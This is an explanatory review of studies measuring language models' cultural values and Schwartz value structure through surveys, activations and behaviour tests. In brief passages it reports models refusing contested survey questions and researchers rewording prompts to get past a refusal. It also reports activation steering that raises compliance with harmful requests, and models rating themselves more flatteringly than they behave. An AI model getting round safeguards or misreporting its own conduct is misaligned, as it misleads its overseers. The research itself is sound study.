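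The denominator also depends on which models are in the study. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the spread between models and lower the ratio for all the others, without making any of them steadier.

A low ratio also doesn't mean that a position is meaningful. Qwen2.5-3B had a low enough ratio to pass on all ten questions, yet its position is above the top of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart. Its answers are repeatable, but they may have little to do with what the questions measure in people.

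Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any question with a ratio above 1 before drawing cultural conclusions. For a typical model in their study, that would remove four of the ten questions. The remaining six would define a different axis for each model, and if the map's scores are formative, the choice of questions determines what they mean. Nguyen and Ahmad also suggest reporting a region instead of a point, which avoids this problem.

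### What a refusal does to a position

Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, always refused the question on national pride and sometimes refused several others. A position on the map requires answers to all ten questions, so neither model has a position.

Refusals leave gaps in the data, and the gaps aren't random, because developers train models to be careful with contested topics. Attitudes to two such topics, homosexuality and abortion, are among those that differ most between countries. Counting a refusal as an answer that never varies would make the model look perfectly consistent on the questions it won't answer, so Nguyen and Ahmad leave those pairs out.

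Filling in a plausible answer doesn't solve the problem, because one answer can greatly change a respondent's position on the map. If people's ratings of homosexuality have a standard deviation of 3.2, as in the Norland example, answers of 1 and 10 are 2.8 standard deviations apart. At roughly 0.6 map units per standard deviation, changing the answer from 1 to 10 moves a respondent by about 1.7 units.

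Rewording a question to get around a refusal can make the answers noisier. To get answers from AceGPT-7B, Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" in life instead of how important God is. That made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

AceGPT-7B would have been a useful test of whether training text explains the Western lean, but it lacked a usable answer on national pride. As an illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the midpoint, which put the model near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Arabic text moves a model towards Arab countries, because the position depends on an invented answer.

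### The same model, measured differently

Models' answers are also unstable on questions beyond these ten. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from international surveys and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries they compared.

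Whether a question has a neutral option can matter even more. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries, it chose "no preference" whenever that option was available. Without that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries.

They also tested whether prompts can steer a model to answer like people from a given country. With an ordinary cultural prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised on example answers, the ratio was 1.94. On these figures, another country's answers would usually be closer to a given country's than those of a model prompted to imitate it.

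The comparison is slightly biased against the models because it compares single choices with national averages. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question whose four answer options are worth 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The option closest to the first country's average is 0.12 away from it, which is more than the 0.10 between the two countries. This rounding can explain a small part of the gap, but far too little to produce a ratio of 6.14.

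Daryani and colleagues' much better results don't contradict this. Their models are newer and gave percentages. Their map also reduces each country to two numbers, so errors on different questions can cancel, and a model can place a country well despite answering individual questions poorly. For example, a model that overestimates Finns' trust and underestimates their happiness can still get Finland's horizontal position right.

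Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, tried to remove the effects of wording with the World Values Benchmark. Johnson developed it at Google in 2022 and 2023 and tested it on LaMDA and PaLM, two early Google models that are no longer available. The benchmark measures the probability that the model assigns to each answer option, rather than collecting answers. It averages these probabilities over 6 to 20 paraphrases of the question, then corrects for answer words that get a high probability whatever the question.

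For the correction, Johnson divides each option's probability by the probability the model gives those words without a substantive question, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "very important" 80% and "not important" 20% when asked a survey question, but 60% and 40% without a substantive question. Dividing gives 1.33 and 0.5, which rescale to 73% and 27%.

These steps changed the results substantially. The smaller of two PaLM models scored 0.29 on the traditional versus secular-rational axis with single prompts, 0.59 with paraphrases, and 0.78 with paraphrases and the correction. The larger model rose from 0.35 to 0.78. Together, the steps raised the smaller model's score by about eight times the original gap between the two models.

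Both models ended up near Spain and Luxembourg, although on some questions, such as belief in hell, their answers were closest to Americans' answers. Johnson considers the corrected positions more valid because they depend less on a bias toward particular words. That is reasonable for studying what a model learned from its training text, but users receive the model's uncorrected answers.

### Which finding survives

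The lean towards self-expression appears across different models, developers, wordings and methods. Greco and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model, fell on the secular, self-expression side when they gave it no persona. Both PaLM models kept a positive self-expression score after Johnson's corrections. The lean is also large compared with the noise. Even if Mistral-7B's entire 2.41-unit shift had been towards survival values, its score would have been 1.25, still on the self-expression side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma2-2B have smaller margins.

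The results for different models are not fully independent. Developers train on overlapping text, several models belong to the same families, and nearly all the prompts were in English. The studies of the map also share its ten questions, including one about happiness and one about signing petitions. A chatbot trained to sound cheerful and cooperative could score high on self-expression on these two questions without valuing it in any deeper sense. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) places models on the same axes using scenarios instead of survey questions.

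"Western" is also an imprecise name for the lean, because the models score similarly only on the horizontal axis. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B were high on self-expression but below zero on the vertical axis, so they have more in common with traditional but self-expressive countries, such as Ireland in the 2005 predictions, than with Sweden.

A friendlier prompt or a different scoring rule would be enough to change which country is nearest to many of these models on the map, or which of two models is more secular. A claim that a particular model "has Finnish values" therefore describes one combination of model, prompt and scoring method. The prompt can have a large effect. When Greco and colleagues used personas that specified religiosity, trust, happiness and seven other characteristics, the same model's answers covered a much wider area of the map than all the countries do.

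## Do language models' values form the same structure as people's?

The Schwartz circle allows a closer comparison between models and people than a position on a map of countries does. Researchers can test whether models rank values as people do, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. They can also test whether a model's scores vary together as people's do, so that a high score for power comes with a high score for achievement and a lower one for benevolence. A model that gave the average human scores on every run would pass the first test but fail the second, because its scores would never vary.

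Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested both. They gave the 57 items of the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times, at each of two temperatures, under each of five kinds of prompt:

- the plain questionnaire
- an instruction to answer as a person who holds one value, which they call a value anchor
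- an age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a short description of a person that the model had written itself
- a title and surname

An anchor describes one of the 19 values in words, such as "obeying all rules and laws", taken from a different questionnaire. The human data came from Schwartz and Cieciuch's study.

### Do models rank values as people do?

For many combinations of model and prompt, the model's ranking of the 19 values had a correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking. The clearest exception was GPT-4 with the plain questionnaire, where the correlation was very low.

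Two rankings of values can correlate at 0.8 and still differ substantially. Shuffling the human ranking within its top six values, its middle ten and its bottom three produces a ranking that still correlates with the original at 0.82 on average. GPT-4's ranking with value anchors at temperature zero also correlates with the human one at 0.82, even though it puts care for nature 4th, where people put it 12th, and hedonism 14th, where people put it 9th.

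The centred averages show more than the ranks do. These are from the value-anchor prompts at temperature zero:

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.10 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | −0.31 | 0.04 | −0.51 | −0.23 |
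| Stimulation | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.98 | −1.57 | −0.68 | −0.99 |
| Power: dominance | −1.40 | −2.14 | −2.14 | −1.86 | −2.30 |

All six models gave tolerance and nature more priority than people do, and pleasure and dominance less. The anchors probably don't explain this. They cover the whole circle, so if a model only favoured the named value and its neighbours, the effects would roughly cancel out in the average. The remaining hierarchy comes from the model, but it could reflect either the model's own leaning or its estimate of how most people would answer.

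Comparing these averages with human ones also assumes that models and people share a baseline, an assumption that often fails even between countries. Ye and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about construct equivalence, which is whether a construct such as a value means the same thing for a model as for a person.

### When does the circle appear?

To compare structures, Rozen and colleagues correlated the values across the 300 runs for each prompt and used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map. They rotated this map to match the human one as closely as possible, then measured the misfit by adding up the squared distances between corresponding values. The misfit is zero if the maps coincide. If they scaled both maps to the same size first, as is usual, two unrelated arrangements of 19 points would have an average misfit of about 0.92.

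This table shows the misfit at temperature 0.7:

| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Written persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

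GPT-4's misfit was 0.92, no better than chance, with the plain questionnaire at temperature zero. With value anchors, every model's misfit was between 0.10 and 0.23 at both temperatures. On the same assumption about scaling, the coordinates of the two aligned maps correlate at √(1 − misfit), or 0.88 to 0.95 for these misfits. Schwartz and Cieciuch counted a human group as matching the common map at roughly this level.

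The plain questionnaire failed partly because the answers often varied too little to correlate. Rozen and colleagues report that it tended to produce either almost identical answers on every run or inconsistent answers to items about the same value. They conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. Only the inconsistent answers support that conclusion, because a person with coherent values who gave the same answers 300 times would produce no map either.

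The value anchors succeed because a model answering as someone who holds a given value scores that value highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the values across the circle lowest. Rozen and colleagues found that a sine wave fits this pattern well for every model except Gemma 2 9B. When the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, such waves are enough to make the correlations between values form a circle too, so the map of 300 runs adds little to the finding about single runs. The map's roundness also comes from the researchers' choice of anchors, which set how much the simulated people would vary in each direction.

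The two Gemma models came about as close to the human circle with names as with anchors, which is more surprising because a title and surname contain no explicit information about values. The differences between these simulated people must come from what the models associate with the names, perhaps ethnic or gender stereotypes, and those associations also follow the circle. Names had no such effect on Gemini Pro or the Llama models.

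### Knowing which values go together

A novelist who has never cared about status can write a character who does, and will know that this character probably wants money and isn't humble. Similarly, a model that plays a person who values obedience may show only that it knows such people tend to value tradition too. Rozen and colleagues point out that the prompt gives instructions about one value and the model fills in the other 18 consistently. This is an achievement, but the model could do it using only its knowledge of people.

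There is direct evidence that a good part of the circle is already in the wording of the questionnaire. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted the 57 items into embeddings, lists of numbers that language models use to represent the meaning of a text. They then compared the embeddings as if they were columns of survey answers, without using any human or simulated respondents.

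At first, nearly all the items were similar because they share so much phrasing ("It is important to him…"), and no pair had the negative correlation expected of opposite values. To remove what the items have in common, Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of the whole questionnaire from each item. After that, the similarities between the 19 values in the embeddings accounted for 55% of the variation in the similarities from human data (a correlation of 0.74), and the map resembled the one from 49 cultural groups.

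An embedding of a sentence about a value doesn't hold that value, so if the sentences alone yield much of the circle, finding the circle in a model's answers can't show that the model holds values. The 45% of the variation that the sentences don't account for could reflect something more, but nobody has shown that models' answers capture that part because the models have priorities of their own.

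Newer models behave much as the older ones did. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave a 40-item version of the questionnaire to seven open models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, and gave a short definition of that value. Similarity to the human map, measured as one minus the misfit, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, compared with about 0.17 for unrelated maps of ten values. Larger models did not consistently do better.

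Yehudai and colleagues also varied the mix of simulated people. Earlier research had found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. They represented this group with the model's answers without a value prompt, and weighted the ten prompted versions by how common each dominant value is among people. Average similarity rose from 0.79 with an equal mix to 0.83 with this one. So part of the match depends on the mix the researcher chooses. Adjusting the mix is useful for simulating a human sample, but the result tells us less about any one model.

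### The circle in a model's internal activity

If the circle came only from role-play, it should disappear when a model answers ordinary questions without being told what to value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle in small open models, mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

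They collected 26,334 real user queries that bear on values and had each model reply twice, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply expressed the value. For each kind of reply, they calculated

value vector = average activation when the value is expressed − average activation when it is not.

This gives each value two vectors, one spontaneous and one prompted. The next step splits each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis. For example, if the vectors were (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shared axis would be horizontal and the difference axis vertical.

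The ten shared axes roughly formed the circle, but the difference axes did not. For Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components captured 72.5% of the variation among the shared axes, compared with a little over 22% expected for ten unrelated directions. The four higher-order values matched their theoretical positions fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, and the ten separate values matched theirs better than chance.

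Han and colleagues' other results suggest why. When they subtracted the spontaneous vector from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476 (unrelated directions would average close to zero). Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along their common direction raised its compliance with one set of harmful requests from 13.3% to 97.2%. A value prompt therefore seems to add largely a general readiness to follow instructions, which is similar whichever value the prompt names.

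This is better evidence than the questionnaires, because the shared axes come partly from replies in which nobody told the model what to value. Han and colleagues also found that adding value vectors to a model's activations raised its scores for the corresponding values, so the vectors affect its answers. But they describe the shared part as value semantics, and it may reflect only what the values mean. A reply can discuss safety at length without putting safety first. And if GPT-4o-mini tends to detect benevolence and universalism in the same replies, that alone will make the two vectors similar.

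Schwartz's theory is about conflict between values, so a more demanding test would be to strengthen one value in a model and check which others weaken. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which researchers would collect a model's questionnaire scores under many steering settings and use an algorithm to infer which values influence which.

### Models among 95,000 survey respondents

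None of this shows whether models fall within the range of human values when nobody has told them to play a particular kind of person. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question on a much larger scale, using 106 models and about 95,000 respondents from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far more recent than GPT-4 but no longer their developers' newest.

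Each model answered 242 survey questions under each of 625 backgrounds, or about 151,000 queries per model. The backgrounds combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, assigned the questions to Schwartz's ten values and averaged the answers for each value. This represented each person, and each model in each background, as a point with ten coordinates.

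They treated each country and each model as a cloud of points and measured the distance between clouds with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects both location and spread. For a single value it reduces to

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If a model averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the distance is about 0.32.

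The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 92% of the squared gap came from the difference in averages, as in the example. The models' clouds were also small, and 11 of the 21 representative models had less total variance than the least varied country.

Comparing models with countries exaggerates how unusual they are, because averages over thousands of people lie close together. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the average distance between individual people is 0.527, more than the distance between any two countries. They sort respondents into five types, and the rarest, with 10.5% of the sample, is centred 0.691 from the world average. Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the world average, at 0.608, and would not stand out as an individual. GPT-5, at 0.974, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1.505, are much further out.

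The small spread is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one person interviewed 625 times would vary less than the people of a nation do. Zhang and colleagues also scored models by the probabilities of their answers, which averages out the randomness of single replies, while each human respondent answered only once.

In a different task, though, models may have expressed a narrower range of values than people. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared 392 morals that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote for stories with 588 that people wrote. The models' morals more often expressed one of Schwartz's values, but may have covered the rarer and more contested values less well. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the judges, so they may have found values more often in the models' morals only because models recognise values more easily in model-written text.

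A bigger problem with the 106-model study is that its ten scores may not measure the values they are named after. Five AI models assigned the survey questions to values by majority vote, and four of the five were also among the models tested. For the question on how important friends are in life, all five chose stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which concerns the people one deals with often, would be the obvious choice. Stimulation and conformity are also on opposite sides of the circle, so anyone who calls friends "very important" gets the top score on that question for two values that should conflict. Zhang and colleagues take the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake.

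The effect on the results seems large. Stimulation is the top value for most of the GPT models, whereas in Rozen and colleagues' data it ranked 16th of 19 for GPT-4. The human results also look wrong. Power is the second most important of the ten values in the worldwide baseline, although people put it last on Schwartz's own questionnaire. The models and respondents differ between the studies, but not by enough to plausibly explain such a reversal.

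Bad labels don't create a gap between models and people, because the same labels apply to both. If a model gave a country's average answer to every question, its average would match that country's whatever the scales were called. So the study is reasonable evidence that many models answer the survey differently from the average citizen of any country, at least when the questions come with these backgrounds. It is poor evidence that the models value excitement highly, because that conclusion depends on the labels.

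### Ranking the same 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced ratings with a forced ranking. They had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns under the same quotas, which allowed only eight statements in the top column and eight in the bottom one. The people sorted the statements by hand. The models ranked all 140, and a program divided each ranking into columns. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, so this evidence is also fairly recent.

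The human sorts fell into three viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues call "empathic protection", "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". A statement's scores on these viewpoints give its position on the human map. To map each model, they ran PCA on ten sorts by that model. The human and model maps matched weakly. After the best rotation, their coordinates had a correlation between 0.04 and 0.37, and the correlation between distances on the two maps was never above 0.18. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each returned the same sort every time, which left no variation to map.

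These low figures are weak evidence about whether models' values conflict as people's do, because the human map comes from differences between people, while each model's map comes from differences between reruns of one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated at 0.997 at temperature zero, so its map shows the structure of very small variations. A map made from ten sorts by one person might match the map of 35 people no better than the models' maps do.

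The average rankings allow a fairer comparison, but they also matched weakly. A model's average ranking typically correlated at only 0.14 with the human viewpoint it most resembled, and the highest correlation was 0.33. The correlations above 0.8 in Rozen and colleagues' study were for 19 broad values, so they don't necessarily contradict this result. A model can rank kindness above power, as people do, and still order dozens of statements about kindness quite differently from them.

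Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.1's repeated sorts at temperature zero correlated at 0.47. By the formula for alpha, an average of three sorts therefore has a reliability of about 0.73, which is also roughly how strongly two such averages should correlate if they reflect the same priorities. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt and compared averages of three sorts, the correlation was 0.10. Chance variation between runs is too small to explain that drop, so the paraphrase must have changed the ranking, and it is unclear which of GPT-5.1's rankings to compare with people's.

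## Do questionnaire scores match what models write and do?

People filling in a questionnaire can recall how they have acted, but a language model usually has no record of its earlier conversations. Its rating of how important honesty is to it may instead reflect what it learned in training about AI assistants in general. If so, the rating could be stable and still reveal little about how that particular model behaves.

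Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. In one test, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers count how often the model gives in on each subject. An accurate prediction would identify the subjects on which the model gives in most. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04 on average. Framing the choice as a conflict between the model's values raised this only to 0.09. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated more strongly with their own behaviour, at 0.16.

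Models predicted better when they saw the exact test questions, with a correlation of 0.24, but asking about AI agents in general again worked at least as well, at 0.28. The predictions therefore seem to draw on some information about AI assistants in general and little about the particular model. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

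A model could fail this test and still have an accurate value profile, because the test measures which situations bring out a behaviour, not the model's overall priorities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* comes closer to testing whether a profile is accurate, because it compares models with each other. Its questionnaire covers chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily, so a poor result can't be blamed on items borrowed from human questionnaires. Across the 25 models, self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with ratings that 151 people gave to samples of the models' behaviour. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, which is about the smallest that can be distinguished from zero with 25 models. For comparison, care for nature correlated at 0.48 with self-reported environmental behaviour among the Cardiff students.

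### Replies to everyday questions

Part of the problem may be that questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure. An item about how important it is to care for nature, for example, comes close to naming the value. Song and colleagues found that models could recognise which value such items measured. When the researchers reworded the items to make this less obvious, models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent.

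In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test from less transparent material. They took 104 queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people, about 46 per reply, rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item PVQ. A reply became an item for a value if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.3 or more with their scores on that value. For example, a reply that advises someone to keep a dull job could measure security, even if it never mentions safety, if people who prize security tend to identify with it.

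With this method, nobody has to judge which value a text expresses. Such judgements can be very inaccurate. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two older datasets in the same way, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labelled value.

Some of the links this method finds between replies and values may be due to chance, however. With 46 raters, two unrelated scores will correlate above 0.3 or below −0.3 about 4% of the time. Checking 520 replies against ten values takes 5,200 correlations, so about 200 would pass that threshold by chance. Han and colleagues found 549, so more than a third of the links could be accidents. Song and colleagues worked out the links from four-fifths of the raters and found that these predicted which replies the remaining fifth identified with. The links are therefore informative as a group, and the accidental ones probably blur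 the differences between values more than they distort them.

Most of the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. These highest and lowest values look much like those from ordinary questionnaires. But the models, like the human raters, rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, so the test still relies on self-rating, though with more realistic material.

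Song and colleagues used the same replies without asking for a rating. For eight open models, they calculated the probability that the model would write each reply. They then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies linked to each value to rank the ten values for each model. Rankings from the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.74 on average, but with the ranking from the replies at only 0.31 and 0.28.

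It is harder to tell which values the questionnaires get wrong. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the 40-item questionnaire. But the replies linked to power answer different queries from those linked to hedonism, and some replies are more predictable than others whatever value they express. Because all eight models scored the same replies, such differences would shift every model's results in the same direction. Song and colleagues found that the overall disagreement remained after they adjusted for length, so length alone does not explain it. The two methods clearly disagree, but that is not good evidence that the models favour power.

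### Choosing between actions

Another approach is to compare the values a model states with the actions it chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to get 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values from Schwartz's older survey, a language model wrote two first-person actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Seven models then rated their agreement with the value and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions. The researchers averaged the results over eight wordings of each task and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree".

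They summarise the match with an F1 score, which here amounts to

F1 = 2 × both reject / (2 × both reject + mismatches),

where "both reject" counts the cases in which the model disagreed with the value and also picked the action against it. The score ignores all the cases in which the model accepted the value both times. Since 70–80% of responses were "agree", F1 can be low even when most pairs match. The last column of the table estimates, from the published figures, how many mismatches there would be if a model's statements and choices were unrelated.

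| Model | F1 | Mismatches among 7,392 pairs | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 19% | 22% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's statements barely predicted its choices. It picked the action that expressed the value nearly every time, including 1,385 times after disagreeing with the value. The other three models in the table, which newer ones have since replaced, had between a third and a half fewer mismatches than chance. Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches were usually the opposite of GPT-3.5-turbo's. It agreed with a value and then picked the action against it 903 times, but disagreed with a value and then picked the action expressing it only 203 times.

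Some of these mismatches probably arise because the actions are poor measures of the values. In one example, a model agreed with loyalty in a religious setting in the United States, then chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, as many loyal people do. Shen and colleagues asked 27 people from the relevant cultures to check a sample of 90 actions, and these people judged 88% to be correct. If the other 12% failed to express the intended value, they could account for much of a 15% gap.

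Choosing between two sentences also differs from what chatbots usually do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) let models write advice in their own words, but told them to commit to one course of action. They turned questionnaire items into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people which action they preferred in each. A judge model then matched each reply from 25 models to one of the actions. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

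Taubenfeld and colleagues compared how models rated themselves on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness with the advice they gave. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas that divided people, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it seems, because how often a model picks the impulsive action depends partly on how tempting the researchers made it. The models' ranking on a trait also often differed between self-ratings and advice, which is a more serious problem for questionnaires. None of the four traits is a Schwartz value, so the results bear more on self-ratings in general than on value profiles.

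### Situations in place of survey questions

Researchers can treat the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map in the same way. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* replaces them with 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. Instead of asking how important religion is, one dilemma asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The model doesn't write an answer. The researchers read off the raw scores it gives to the letters A and B as its next word and calculate

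P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and b the score for the other. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give P = 0.73. Randomly switching which option is A limits the effect of any preference for one letter.

Using dilemmas avoids two problems the researchers had when they put the survey questions directly to three small open models. Llama 3.2 refused to answer 30% of them when the prompt included a detailed national persona, and 40% of Qwen3's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. With dilemmas, every question produces a usable number, and all three models moved further towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

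That doesn't make the new positions more accurate. A devout employee might support elective holidays out of fairness to colleagues of other faiths, but this choice would be scored as secular. To test whether the dilemmas measure the same things as the survey, the researchers gave both to 65 people in Vietnam. Survey answers were significantly related to choices for six of the ten topics. With so few respondents, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship for the other four, but those dilemmas are a doubtful substitute for the survey questions until someone finds one. The researchers also stretched P to fit the map's scale, so a model's distance from Denmark depends partly on how extreme the two options are. Nobody knows what position Danes would get if they answered the same dilemmas.

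Forced choices between values can be used to compare models only if every model faces the same cases. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models choose between pairs of Schwartz values, but each model first had to write the dilemma itself. A model that tends to write stories about imminent danger will often choose security. Four models put universalism first and four put security first, but this could reflect the stories they wrote as much as their priorities. Lee acknowledges that the models did not face identical dilemmas. With two options and five versions of each dilemma, at least three versions must lead to the same choice, yet Lee treats this as a sign of stable preferences. All five versions led to the same choice in 57–69% of cases, far above the 6% expected from coin tosses, but many choices still depended on the story.

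### Who decides which value a text expresses?

Researchers can avoid fixed answer options by letting models write freely and labelling the text with Schwartz's values. Another language model usually does the labelling, because there is too much text for people to read. The accuracy of the resulting profile is therefore limited by the accuracy of that model's labels.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 models label 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The models ranked the right value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time, compared with 10% and 30% for guessing. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right 85.9% of the time.

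A model's answer counted as right if it matched the label that two other models had agreed on when the researchers built the dataset. Human annotators chose that label 78.1% of the time, and two people reading the same text agreed on only 62.4% of texts. Gemma matched the label more often than people did, perhaps only because it reads texts the way other models do. The texts were also unusually clear. The two models had agreed on only about a third of the texts they both labelled, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of those.

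Of the errors, 50.9% were between neighbours on the circle. If each model had made the same number of errors and used each wrong label equally often, but at random, the figure would have been 24.4%. The models' labels therefore tend to fall in the right part of the circle. But neighbouring values can belong to different higher-order values, as security and power do, and 55.5% of all errors were between different higher-order values.

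The errors also don't cancel out. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but made the opposite mistake only 2.9% of the time. A chatbot that argued for equal rights for everyone could be scored as mainly valuing kindness to people close to it. Over the whole set, the labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. A difference of that size between two chatbots might come entirely from the labeller.

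It is doubtful that less carefully chosen texts have a single right label. When Epstein and colleagues had people rate 5,211 social media posts on 19 values, the ratings of two readers of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.201. This measure can understate agreement. If each reader sees a trace of just one value and they pick different ones, the correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that 17 values are absent. Posts in which both readers see no values are excluded. Still, some of the disagreement is real. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

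| Whose ratings are compared with one reader's? | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to that reader | 0.334 |

Without extra training, GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. The trained version did better, but it learned from averaged ratings, which are usually closer to any one reader's ratings than another reader's are. The adjusted version used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions, so it can give two people different labels for the same post. This is useful for sorting someone's news feed, but less useful to a researcher who wants one value profile for a chatbot and has to decide whose reading to use.

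The choice of labeller can also change how much human writing seems to fit Schwartz's list. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both checked the morals of stories for each of the ten values. The table shows the share of morals in which each model found none.

| Labeller | Morals written by people | Morals written by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

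GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to about 211 of the 588 human morals, and Gemini assigned none to about 28. Yet the two models agreed on 85.3% of their individual yes-or-no decisions. With ten decisions per moral, they disagreed about 1.5 times per moral on average, which is enough to explain how their totals could differ so much. We can't tell from these labels whether the ten values miss a third of the lessons people draw from stories or a twentieth.

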